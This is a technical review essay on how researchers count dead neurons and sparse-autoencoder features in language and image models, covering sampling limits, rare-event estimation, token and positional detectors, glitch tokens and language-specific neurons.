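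The predicted share of dead features also falls very slowly as the sample grows. Simon and colleagues justify their sample of 100,000 by observing that dead-feature counts level off at around that size. But at γ = 5 the formula predicts a fall of only about three percentage points between 100,000 and a million inputs, which would look much like a plateau on a graph. They also say the predictions are insensitive to N, since C rises only from 3.7 to 4.8 as N goes from 10,000 to a million. This is true at γ = 20, but at γ = 2 the same increase in N cuts the predicted share from about 3% to under 1%.

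In tests on artificial data, the formula closely matched the measured rates. Simon and colleagues then compared γ with the share of dead features in 454 combinations of model and layer, covering models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.82. It was 0.89 for SAEs that keep only the k largest pre-activations on each input and set the rest to zero. In these SAEs, a feature is dead if it never makes the top k, even if its pre-activation is sometimes positive. The formula for this case is Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) and n is the number of features. These correlations are strong for a formula with nothing fitted to the data, but they only show that γ puts the layers in roughly the right order.

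On some layers the formula predicted more dead features than there were. Simon and colleagues attributed this to heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. They measured the largest signal among 100,000 inputs for 5,000 random directions in layer 29 of ESM3, a protein model. The median was 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. The formula classes a feature with a shift of −6 standard deviations as dead, but on this layer a few extreme inputs make it fire. Layers with nearly normal activations matched the formula to within 1%, while heavier-tailed ones had 5–9% fewer dead features than predicted. Heavy tails also make a small sample less reliable, because whether a unit counts as alive can depend on a few rare inputs.

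Subtracting the average activation before training removes the shift. On AlphaFold3 this cut the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5%, and on ESM3 from 83% to almost none, which is good evidence that the shift was the cause. But on the genome model Evo1, 73% were still dead at the start. Nearly all the variation in its activations lies in four directions out of 4,096, which leaves few features able to reach the top k.

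Neurons in a trained language model have biases and non-random weights, so Φ(−C/γ) does not predict how many of them are dead. The split into a constant and a varying part still applies, with the bias added to the constant part.

### The 10-million-token rule

SAE researchers customarily count a feature as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, taking it from Templeton and colleagues, who had trained an SAE with 34 million features. By this rule, up to 90% of features were dead when Gao and colleagues did nothing to prevent it, and 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features.

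A feature that has been silent for 10 million tokens may still fire on an average of 3 tokens in every 10 million. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, over which such a feature would fire about 12,000 times. However, they used the 10-million-token cutoff to choose which features should get an extra training signal. A mistake there does little harm, because at worst a rare but live feature gets help it didn't need.

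More recent work does not always use 10 million tokens. Simon and colleagues count a feature as dead during training if it has not activated in 256,000 examples, and they use 100,000 held-out examples for their final counts. By the rule of three, no activations in 100,000 examples gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the firing rate, a hundred times weaker than the bound from 10 million tokens.

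But the smaller sample is not necessarily the worse test, because the SAEs differ so much in size. Simon and colleagues usually had 8,192 features, with 64 active on each input, so the average feature fired on 0.8% of inputs. A feature with a hundredth of that rate would still fire about eight times in 100,000 inputs and would almost certainly count as alive. In an SAE with 16 million features and, say, 32 active on each token, the average feature fires only 20 times in 10 million tokens, and a feature with a hundredth of that rate would be silent 82% of the time. If the number of tokens stays fixed, rare features are therefore more likely to be counted as dead as SAEs grow. It would make more sense to set the window in proportion to the number of features divided by the number active per token.

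### Estimating events too rare to sample

If the rates that matter are too low to measure by sampling, it may be possible to estimate them indirectly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this for the probability that a small transformer ranks a particular token as the most likely next one. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

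Wu and Hilton's first approach, importance sampling, draws texts from an altered source that makes the event more common, then corrects for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability of text x under the original source and q(x) its probability under the altered one, each text that produces the event gets a weight of p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a neuron fires on one text in 10 million from the original source and one in ten from the altered source. If the texts from the altered source that make it fire have an average weight of one in a million, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.000001, or one in 10 million. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find such sources.

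Their second approach records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them and calculates the event's probability from that distribution, without looking for inputs that cause the event. In the best version, they split each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

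Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling. The simplest method, which fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. Fitting a normal curve to a silent neuron's pre-activations may work just as poorly. The experiments used artificial inputs in which each token was drawn independently, so that p(x) was easy to calculate, but it is much harder to obtain for real text.

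Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest targets and so returns an estimate of zero. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For a neuron, one could first estimate how often the pre-activation exceeds −4, then how often it exceeds −3 among the cases above −4, and so on up to zero. If one case in ten passes each level, eight levels reach one in 100 million. Parulekar and Liu search among activation vectors instead of texts. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the older method, which uses synthetic vectors, on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. If underestimates counted for much more, the older method could do better, because it tends to overestimate.

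Searching over activation vectors instead of texts is a problem for dead neurons in particular. The search uses a distribution fitted to the activations, which usually gives some probability to every region of the space. The estimated firing rate would then be positive for any neuron with non-zero weights, even one that no text can activate.

Another group of methods uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that predicts the largest values in a big sample from those in a smaller one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) took sets of 100 to 1,000 test queries in which the probability of a harmful output stayed below some threshold, and forecast how often it would exceed that threshold in later use. The forecasts worked well but depended heavily on the choice of curve, and a log-normal curve gave far too low a frequency. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output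 Distributions* (2026) similarly uses risk estimates for individual queries to forecast the worst case among n new ones.

All four studies estimate the probability of something in a model's output, and nobody appears to have applied their methods to neuron firing rates. This looks feasible, because a silent neuron still has a pre-activation on every token. One could record the highest pre-activation in each document, fit a curve to the top of the distribution and estimate how often that maximum would exceed zero.

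The forecast would work only for neurons that approach their threshold gradually. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is −3 on ordinary tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and +4 on one rare token that the sample doesn't contain. Zero is ten standard deviations above the sample average, so a normal curve fitted to the sample would give a firing rate of about 10⁻²³, when the true rate is the frequency of the rare token.

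## Can a missing token or position make a live neuron look dead?

A neuron that responds to only one rare token looks dead on any text that lacks the token. Voita and colleagues found thousands of neurons of roughly this kind in the largest OPT model they tested. The same study counted the model's dead neurons, so its results give some idea of how many of those may have looked dead only because the test text lacked their token.

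### The count in the OPT models

Voita and colleagues tested OPT models, a family of openly available language models whose neurons use ReLU, with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. They could test even the largest on a single graphics processor because they loaded one layer at a time and recorded only whether each neuron fired.

The count of dead neurons in OPT was based on over 20 million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, Stack Exchange, computer code, mathematics problems, court opinions, abstracts of medical papers and proceedings of the European Parliament. Some of this text came from held-out parts of OPT's training datasets.

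In some layers of the 66b model, more than 70% of neurons never fired. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and live neurons fired least often in the layers with the most dead neurons.

Voita and colleagues explain this by the kind of pattern each layer handles. Early layers deal mostly with simple patterns, such as particular words. These are limited in number, so a model with enough neurons can dedicate some neurons to a single pattern each. Later layers represent far more meanings than they have neurons, so most of their neurons have to serve several purposes and fire more often.

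They give two possible explanations for the count. The silent neurons may never be able to fire, or they may respond to patterns so rare that the sample didn't contain them. They argue that the second explanation would further support the idea that models dedicate neurons to specific patterns. The first also fits their account, since a layer with more neurons than simple patterns could have some left over. But if the count fits the account either way, it can't be used to test the account, so the evidence has to come from neurons that did fire.

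### Neurons that detect a token

Voita and colleagues call some of these neurons token detectors. To find them, they first picked neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of firings. They then kept only the tokens on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time. The neuron is a token detector if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its firings.

Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times. The token "weather" appears 800 times and the neuron fires on 780 of them (97.5%), while "Weather" appears 200 times and the neuron fires on 192 (96%). Together the two tokens account for 972 of the 1,000 firings, so the neuron passes.

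The 66b model has 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to variants of one word. For example, one in an early layer fires on "weather" and "Weather", with or without a space in front. Together the detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens, and those in each layer mostly cover tokens that earlier layers do not.

These criteria set no minimum number of firings. A neuron that fired once, on a token that appeared once, would pass every test with 100%, so some of the 5,351 may rest on very little evidence. Voita and colleagues also looked for detectors in a smaller sample of about 5 million tokens, where rare tokens are more likely to appear only once.

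A detector can't count as alive if its token never appears in the test sample. Suppose the token makes up one in every 10 million tokens of the training data. OPT's training data had 180 billion tokens, so the token would have appeared about 18,000 times. A sample of 20 million tokens would contain it twice on average, with an e⁻², or 14%, chance of not containing it at all.

| Frequency of the token | Occurrences in 180 billion tokens | Chance that 20 million tokens contain none |
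|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 180,000 | 0.0000002% |
| 1 in 10 million | 18,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,800 | 82% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 180 | 98% |

The table assumes that occurrences are independent. If the token in the second row appears five times in each document that contains it, the chance of missing it rises from 14% to 67%. The table's frequencies are made up, but real ones vary at least as widely. Land and Bartolo (2024) found in *Fishing for Magikarp* that token counts in the training data of the open model OLMo spanned ten orders of magnitude.

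### Could rare patterns explain the dead neurons?

Each layer of the 66b model has 36,864 neurons, so a layer in which 70% are dead has about 25,800 dead neurons, almost five times the number of token detectors in the whole model. OPT's vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, and a varied sample of 20 million tokens should contain most of them. Missing tokens can therefore explain only a small share of the dead neurons, unless many neurons respond to the same missing token.

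Missing combinations of tokens could explain many more silent neurons. Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond to particular three-token sequences, and the number of sequences with their own neuron rose sharply in the 30b model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion such sequences, but a sample of 20 million tokens can contain at most 20 million of them. Rare patterns missing from the sample could therefore explain any number of silent neurons, which makes this explanation very hard to refute.

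The 350m model doesn't fit this account, though. It has more neurons than the 125m model, so it should have at least as many dead ones, but it has none. Voita and colleagues point out that it applies its normalisation layers after the attention and feed-forward blocks, while the other OPT models apply them before. If this difference can eliminate dead neurons, the balance between patterns and neurons can't be the whole explanation.

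One could test whether the sample was large enough by splitting it in two and counting how many of the neurons silent on the first half fire on the second. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* defines this measure for SAE features during training, using windows of 10 to 50 million tokens, and calls it the recovery rate. A high recovery rate would mean that many neurons were silent only because the first half lacked the patterns that activate them. Voita and colleagues report only one total for the whole sample.

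### Neurons that depend on position

While studying dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed some that never fired except at the first few positions in a text, whatever the text was about. They then searched for neurons whose firing depends on position, using blocks of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code. Let f be a neuron's overall firing rate and fₚ its firing rate at position p. For a block of T tokens, the measure is

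I = (1/T) · Σₚ [ fₚ log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f)) ]

The mutual information between position and firing is zero if a neuron fires equally often at every position. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if its mutual information was above 0.05.

Some of these neurons fire in regularly repeating ranges of positions. In the second layer of the 125m model, ten of them together cover all 2,048 positions. Others fire only before or only after a certain position. Larger models lack the repeating kind and have coarser patterns instead.

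The 0.05 cutoff leaves out many neurons that fire only at the start. If a neuron fires at exactly the first k positions of every block and nowhere else, the formula reduces to

I = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), where q = k/2,048

For k = 10 this is 0.03 with natural logarithms and 0.045 with base 2, so the neuron fails either way, even though position completely determines its behaviour. The published charts of positional neurons probably omit many of the neurons that prompted the search.

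How researchers cut the text into blocks can determine whether neurons like these look dead. Here is how 20 million tokens divide up if every block is full.

| Block length | Number of blocks | Examples of each position tested | Positions never tested, out of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 156,250 | 156,250 | 1,920 |
| 512 | 39,063 | 39,063 | 1,536 |
| 2,048 | 9,766 | 9,766 | 0 |

With blocks of 128 tokens, a neuron that fires only after position 1,000 looks dead however much text we use. If we split 20 million tokens into blocks of 2,048, we test every position, but each one only 9,766 times. If the neuron never fires at a given position in those tests, then by the rule of three we can rule out only firing rates above about 3 in 10,000 there, a much weaker bound than 20 million tests of that position would give.

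The bound matters most for neurons that need both a particular token and a particular position to fire. Suppose a neuron fires on a token with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, but only when that token is among the first four in a block. The token appears about 200 times in the sample. In blocks of 2,048 tokens, it appears among the first four 0.4 times on average, so the neuron has a 68% chance of looking dead. In blocks of 128, it would appear there about six times, and the neuron would almost certainly fire.

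Voita and colleagues give the block length for their tests of position but not for their count of dead neurons, so it is unclear how well that count covered the earliest or latest positions.

### Dropping the begin-of-text token

Many language models expect every input to start with a special token that marks the beginning of the text. Voita and colleagues left this token out when they looked for token detectors, because many neurons fire mostly on it.

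Suppose a neuron fires only on the begin-of-text token. In 9,766 blocks it fires 9,766 times, or on 0.05% of tokens, so it counts as alive under the "any output above zero" rule. If a researcher drops that token, or leaves the first position out of the count, the same neuron looks dead.

Those 9,766 firings are also much weaker evidence than they seem. In a model like OPT, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing comes before the begin-of-text token, so each neuron gives the same output on it every time, and the sample has only one distinct input at that position. At the next position, the input can be any of about 50,000 tokens, and 9,766 blocks can cover at most a fifth of them. Prompts made of the begin-of-text token plus one other token could cover them all.

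Evidence also suggests that the begin-of-text token affects later positions. In many transformers, later tokens direct a large share of their attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), removing the begin-of-text token removes the sink in models that always had the token first in training. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that removing it affects only the shallowest layers. The results may differ because the models were trained differently. Both papers concern attention rather than neurons, but OPT's dead neurons are also in early layers, so a count there could be especially sensitive to whether the begin-of-text token is included.

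*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single neuron in LLaMA-2's first feed-forward layer perfectly separates first tokens from all later ones. It also identifies "sink neurons" that give the first token's vector its unusually large size. Setting them to zero shrank the vectors of both the begin-of-text token and tokens in long runs of one repeated token. So a neuron that seems to respond only to the start of a text may also respond to long repeated runs later on, which are rare in ordinary text.

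### Later counts

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that 23.35% of neurons were dead in the first layer of the 6.7b OPT model, 0.24% in the middle layer and 0.14% in the last. Storing the weights with lower precision hardly changed these figures. These results are consistent with Voita and colleagues' findings about where the dead neurons are, but they can't confirm the figure of 70%, which came from a much larger model.

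Singh and Sajjad used question-answering, toxicity and film-review datasets, with many short prompts. All the yes-or-no questions shown in the paper start with the same instruction, to answer only true or false. Because the text before the question never varies, each neuron gives the same output on each token of the instruction, so 10,000 such prompts test it on those tokens no more than one prompt would. Short prompts also leave late positions untested. Both effects can only add to the number of neurons that look dead, and they may explain why Singh and Sajjad found a few in the middle and last layers, where Voita and colleagues found none.

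The same study found 21.5% of neurons dead in the first layer of Phi-2, which uses GELU, but at most 0.05% in any tested layer of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen, which use SiLU. It counted a neuron in these models as dead if its output always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. Singh and Sajjad suggest that SiLU is the reason for the low counts. Part of the difference may also come from this rule, because, apart from a narrow range of pre-activations around zero, a GELU output is within these limits when the pre-activation is below about −1.5, but a SiLU output only when it is below about −3.5.

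Two other studies used much less text per test. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) discusses neurons that are silent on a batch of 8,192 tokens. It acknowledges that such neurons can fire again, but argues, based on a test at step 50,000 of 1 million, that the model has effectively dropped any that are still unused after an early point in training. That may well be true of most of them, but nearly every detector of a rare token would also be silent on a batch that small. Cetin and colleagues count a neuron as dead for a training step if it is silent on all of that step's tokens, a little over 1 million. With their recommended setting, more than 30% of neurons were dead by this test. That figure isn't comparable with OPT's because they had added a penalty that pushes neuron outputs towards zero.

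*Aurora* found the same pattern as in OPT in a newer model, Rnj-1. A large share of neurons in its early layers are dead, but fewer than 0.1% are dead in each layer after the tenth. *Aurora* suggests a different explanation, that neuron death may be a general problem with Muon, a recent optimizer that can update some neurons' weights much more than others. OPT's developers didn't use Muon, so this can't explain the OPT result, but it shows that dead neurons in early layers need not indicate specialisation.

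### Glitch tokens and special tokens

Some tokens are in a model's vocabulary but almost never in its training data. Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model, often using different text. Land and Bartolo call these tokens under-trained, and others call them glitch tokens because they can make a model produce nonsense. The best-known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". Land and Bartolo looked for tokens with unusual embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output), then checked whether the model could repeat them. Typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary failed.

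OPT probably has glitch tokens too. It uses GPT-2's tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo found that models that reused this tokenizer but trained on different text had more under-trained tokens than GPT-2. They confirmed 200 in GPT-J and 103 in Phi-2, compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2 model they tested.

A neuron that is silent on all the training data may still fire on a token that never appears there, even if it has learned nothing about that token. In many models, training on the text doesn't update an unseen token's input embedding, so the embedding stays near its random starting value or shrinks towards zero. Firing on such a token shows that the neuron can fire, but it is poor evidence that the neuron detects a rare pattern.

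Some tokens are unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces them from any text. Land and Bartolo found over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens in the Command R models. A neuron that fires only on an unreachable token is alive if "all inputs" means all token sequences, but dead if it means only the sequences the tokenizer can produce from text.

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) recorded feed-forward neurons on glitch tokens in five chat models. They asked each model to repeat a token and counted it as a glitch token if the model failed. In Llama-2-7b-chat, 6,425 of 32,000 tokens failed, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 glitch tokens in the 7b Llama 2 model. The model had therefore probably seen most of the 6,425 in training but couldn't repeat them in this test.

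Zhang and colleagues then took a tenth of the normal tokens, about 2,500 for Llama 2, and listed the neurons whose output never rose above 1 on any of them. They describe some of these neurons as abnormally active on glitch tokens. Their repair method, which turns those neurons down and turns up others that are usually active, fixed about half of the glitch tokens on average. This is direct evidence that a neuron can look quiet on one set of tokens and respond to another.

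This test is weaker evidence about dead neurons, because a neuron with an output of 0.9 would count as quiet. It also used one fixed prompt rather than ordinary text. In Llama 2, it covered only layers 19 to 28 of 32, whereas OPT's dead neurons are in the first half of the model. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many quiet neurons became active.

Later work has focused on finding glitch tokens, as in *GlitchMiner* (2024), and repairing them, as in *GlitchPatch* (2026). Nobody appears to have published a count of neurons that are dead on a large text sample but fire on glitch tokens.

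Zhang and colleagues also give no separate results for special tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in chat models. Some special tokens appear in ordinary text. Land and Bartolo expected certain tokens to be untrained but found signs that they had appeared in training data, probably because programming guides and code mention them. Other special tokens are nearly absent from web text but appear in every chat. A neuron that fires only on a turn marker could stay silent through 20 million tokens of web text and then fire several times in a single short chat.

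## Do neurons that are silent on English web text fire on code, mathematics or other languages?

A neuron that responds only to computer code or only to Thai will look dead on English web pages. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) warned early on about relying on a single dataset. They ran a large set of sentences through BERT, an older language model, and read the ones that most activated a chosen unit in its final layer. The sentences seemed to share a pattern, but a different dataset could suggest a different one. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and partly to the datasets, since any collection of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. They recommended using several datasets, and the same advice applies to testing whether a neuron is dead.

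If "dead" means that a neuron never fires on a sample, adding a second sample has a simple effect. Let D(S) be the set of neurons that never fire on sample S. Then

D(web text and code together) = D(web text) ∩ D(code)

Testing on code as well as English web text can therefore remove neurons from the list of dead ones but never add any, and the important question is how many it removes.

### The same neurons were dead on four datasets

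The most direct recent test is in *Aurora*, where Dewulf and colleagues examined two models that other groups had trained with Muon, Laguna-XS.2 and the 8.3-billion-parameter Rnj-1. They froze each model's weights, ran it on one dataset at a time, and calculated gradients as if they were training it. They kept running averages of recent gradients, called momentum buffers. For Rnj-1, they did this for 1,000 steps and examined the neurons every 100 steps.

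Their rule combines a neuron's output with its row leverage, which measures how large an update Muon would give to that neuron's weights. Muon turns the momentum buffer into an update matrix with one row per neuron, and a neuron's leverage is the squared length of its row. If a layer has m neurons and each receives n numbers, with m larger than n, the average leverage is n/m. A neuron counts as dead on a dataset if it meets both of these conditions:

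- its leverage is below 1% of the average in both momentum buffers, one for each of the gated neuron's two sets of input weights
- its average output size (the root mean square) is below 5% of the layer's median

Dewulf and colleagues chose these cutoffs because the cutoffs accurately identified dead neurons in networks the team had trained. In Rnj-1, nearly all neurons met both conditions or neither. The exceptions were some neurons in later layers that had low leverage but strong outputs.

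| Dataset | Kind of text | Dead in Rnj-1, of 524,288 | Dead in Laguna-XS.2's first layer, of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | educational web pages | 5,633 | 2,341 |
| Nemotron-CC v2, high-quality part | web text | 5,628 | 2,340 |
| Nemotron-CC-Code | code | 5,626 | 2,340 |
| UltraData-Math | mathematics questions and answers | 5,627 | 2,338 |

About 1.1% of Rnj-1's neurons were dead on each of the four datasets. Of the neurons that were dead on at least one dataset, 99.7% were dead on all four, and only about 17 were dead on some datasets but not others. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28.5% of the first layer was dead, and the dead neurons were again almost all the same across datasets.

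Dewulf and colleagues concluded that these neurons contribute little to the network on any text, rather than being specialised in features that some kinds of text lack. The results are good evidence against one version of the specialisation idea, in which a neuron responds regularly to code but is dead on educational web pages. Very few of these 5,600 neurons can fit that description. The datasets also differed enough to make the comparison informative, since Rnj-1 needed 0.69 bits per byte to predict the educational web pages but only 0.22 to predict the mathematics.

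Laguna-XS.2's other layers support the same conclusion. They are mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small feed-forward networks and send each token through only a few of them. Each network has fewer neurons than inputs, so Muon spreads its updates evenly over the neurons. Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons there. The dead neurons are therefore in the layers where Muon can leave some neurons almost untrained, and there is no reason to expect such neurons to respond more to code than to web text.

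The test has several limits, though. The most important is that its rule measures a weak average response, which is not the same as never firing. Suppose a neuron outputs nothing on most tokens, but on a share f of them its output is A times the layer's median. Its root mean square is then A√f times the median, which is below 5% whenever

f < (0.05/A)²

With A = 1, the neuron could fire on nearly one token in 400 and still meet the output condition. With A = 10, it could fire on nearly one token in 40,000, or nearly 25 million times over a trillion tokens of training.

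The leverage condition may keep some of these neurons from being classed as dead, because a rare token can produce a large gradient. But the momentum buffer decays, so if each step keeps 95% of the old buffer, for example, a gradient from 100 steps earlier has shrunk to 0.6% of its original size. A neuron that responds to one rare programming idiom could therefore be classed as dead on the code dataset as well as on the other three. The test is much stronger evidence against neurons specialising in code as a whole than against neurons specialising in something rare within it.

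None of the four datasets is a collection of text in a language with little training data, and none was built by deliberately searching for unusual tokens. Dewulf and colleagues couldn't use the models' own training data because they knew of no open model trained with Muon whose data is also public. They present the check as preliminary, partly because it covers only finished models, in which it is harder to tell a dead neuron from one that has settled on a stable feature.

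Both models' developers used the Muon optimizer and OPT's didn't, so the result doesn't show what OPT's dead neurons are. The same comparison would be easy to run on OPT, since Voita and colleagues' sample also included code and mathematics.

### Silent on one prompt

Other studies seem to point the opposite way, finding that silence depends heavily on the input. *Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) studied BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, using test questions in ten languages, including English, Thai, Turkish and Chinese. Each question appeared in all ten, so that differences in activation would come from the language rather than the content. The study looked only at the last token of each prompt, where the model predicts its answer, and counted a neuron as active if its output there was above zero.

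For each question, each neuron fell into one of four groups. All-shared neurons were active in all ten languages, partial-shared neurons in several but not all, specific neurons in exactly one, and non-activated neurons in none. The non-activated group was usually the largest, but its members changed from question to question. In the task that tested factual knowledge, fewer than 10% of non-activated neurons stayed inactive on every question.

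If most neurons fire occasionally, we would expect many to be silent on any one prompt but few to be silent on every prompt. Suppose a neuron fires on the last token of 5% of questions, in at least one language each time. It is silent on the other 95%, but the chance that it is silent on all of 200 questions is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

Wang and colleagues also found that fewer than 0.8% of the non-activated neurons stayed silent on the other tokens of the prompt. Any neuron that is dead on all inputs would be among these, so such neurons make up less than 0.8% of BLOOMZ's total. The true figure is probably even lower, because neurons look dead more often on short prompts than on long texts. Singh and Sajjad found 23% of neurons dead in the first layer of an OPT model of similar size. The two models use different activation functions, but both studies counted a neuron as silent when its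 pre-activation was negative, so the difference is real, though the tests used different text.

Wang and colleagues concluded that people should be careful about pruning inactive neurons. That is sound advice when the list of inactive neurons comes from one prompt, but Dewulf and colleagues made their list from 1,000 steps of text on each of four datasets.

The choice of languages also changes the groups. A neuron that is specific to French in a test of three languages may also fire on Turkish when the test has nine. Adding a language can only shrink the non-activated group, just as adding code can only shorten a list of dead neurons. When Wang and colleagues went from three languages to nine on another task, the share of partial-shared neurons rose noticeably.

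### Silent on one class of images

In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) found a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units on four collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 classes (CIFAR-100). They called a unit dead in a class if no training image of that class activated it. The figures below are for the last hidden layer at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

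| Images | Training images per class | Units dead in an average class | Units dead in some classes but not all |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,000 | 26% | 60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6,000 | 29% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 24% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 56% | more than 99.9% |

The effect of the probe dataset on the verdict is clearest in the CIFAR-100 networks. An average unit was dead in 56 of the 100 classes, but at most about one unit in the layer was dead in all of them. Someone who tested such a network on images from only one class would, on average, find more than half the layer dead. The smaller sample may explain part of this high figure, since by the rule of three, silence on 500 images rules out only firing rates above about 0.6%. With 100 classes, a unit also has many more chances to be dead in one and alive in another.

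The count also fell and then rose during training. In MNIST, an average of 781 units per class were dead before training, 570 late in training and 1,058 at the end, and the other three collections followed the same pattern. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto suggest that units may fall silent for entire classes because of neural collapse, in which a classifier's last-layer activations become almost identical for all images of the same class. If 5,000 images of the digit 7 produce nearly the same vector, a unit will tend to fire on all of them or on none. They stress that their evidence is only correlational, and they did not test other activation functions.

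None of this conflicts with the result for Rnj-1. A unit that is dead in one class or on one prompt has been tested on only a small, uniform part of the data. Dewulf and colleagues' datasets each covered many subjects, so their dead neurons exclude any that responded often enough to one of those subjects.

The studies also cover different parts of the network. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's figures are for the last hidden layer, where the network has nearly finished sorting images into classes, while dead neurons in language models are mostly in the first layers, which handle simpler patterns. Neurons that are silent for some classes but not others are therefore probably more common near the end of a classifier than near the start of a language model.

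### Neurons that respond to particular languages

Researchers have also looked for neurons that respond mainly to one language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of seven languages through LLaMA-2 and other models and recorded how often each neuron fired in each language. (For LLaMA-2, which has gated neurons, this means how often the gate was above zero.) They rescaled a neuron's seven firing rates to add up to 1, giving q₁, …, q₇, and calculated the entropy

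H = −(q₁ log q₁ + … + q₇ log q₇)

A neuron's entropy is zero if it fires in only one language and highest, at log 7 (about 1.95), if it fires equally often in all seven. A neuron counts as language-specific if its entropy is among the lowest 1% and it fires often enough in at least one language, which in the 70b model meant on more than 51.5% of tokens.

About 23,000 of the 70b model's 2.29 million neurons qualified as language-specific. Only 836 were specific to English, compared with 4,980 to 6,154 for each of the other languages, and some neurons counted for more than one language. When Tang and colleagues set the French neurons to zero, the model became much worse at French, somewhat worse at Spanish, and only slightly worse at the other languages. These neurons therefore contribute to the model's abilities in ways that a test on English text would mostly miss.

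Around 7,000 of the language-specific neurons are in the second layer, while layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and the number rises again near the end of the network. The dead neurons in OPT are also in early layers, so testing only on English is most likely to wrongly label neurons as dead in the layers where people find the most dead neurons.

However, the 23,000 language-specific neurons are not necessarily silent in English. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the other languages. Its entropy is low, about 0.47, but it would fire about a million times in 100 million tokens of English. The list also leaves out some neurons that are silent in English. One that fires on 5% of Japanese tokens and nothing else has an entropy of zero but fails the 51.5% requirement. No published study seems to report how many neurons are silent in English and active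 in another language, although firing rates like those Tang and colleagues recorded would be enough to calculate this.

Other studies use definitions even further from "never fires". *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) describes a baseline that counts a neuron as activated for a language only if its output is above zero throughout every sentence. A neuron can fail that test for English and still fire on most English tokens.

 

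The choice of test languages also matters. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) lists language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1, including 1,492 for Tibetan and 617 for Maltese but only 269 for French at its strictest cutoff. Some of the Tibetan neurons may react to an unfamiliar script rather than hold knowledge of the language, and the counts don't distinguish between the two. Either way, a test on English, French and Chinese would reveal little about them.

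Newer models may depend less on neurons that serve only some languages. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 open models on six languages, including Thai and Swahili. Within a model series, later models had a higher ratio of neurons that mattered in all six languages to neurons that mattered in only some. If that trend holds, English text should activate more of the neurons a model uses for other languages. But the paper counted a neuron as activated only if removing it clearly changed the model's output on every sentence tested. This standard excludes neurons that fire rarely, and the neurons that met it for each language were well under 1% of the total.

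Negative outputs cause a further problem in models that use SiLU. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole range of a neuron's gate values across seven languages, not just whether the gate is above zero. It measures how much the distributions overlap for each pair of languages and selects neurons for which one language stands apart from the rest. Of the neurons it selects for English, 63–72% have a negative average gate value on English text, so a rule that counts only positive values would mostly treat them as inactive there.

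English neurons with negative average gate values still affect the output. When the researchers changed these neurons' gate values to make a model switch from English to another language, it produced the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 15% when they changed the neurons with positive averages. The negative group was larger, but its 68 best neurons, the same number as in the positive group, did just as well as the whole group. This result doesn't carry over to ReLU, but in a SiLU model, a neuron that looks silent in English may help keep the output in English.

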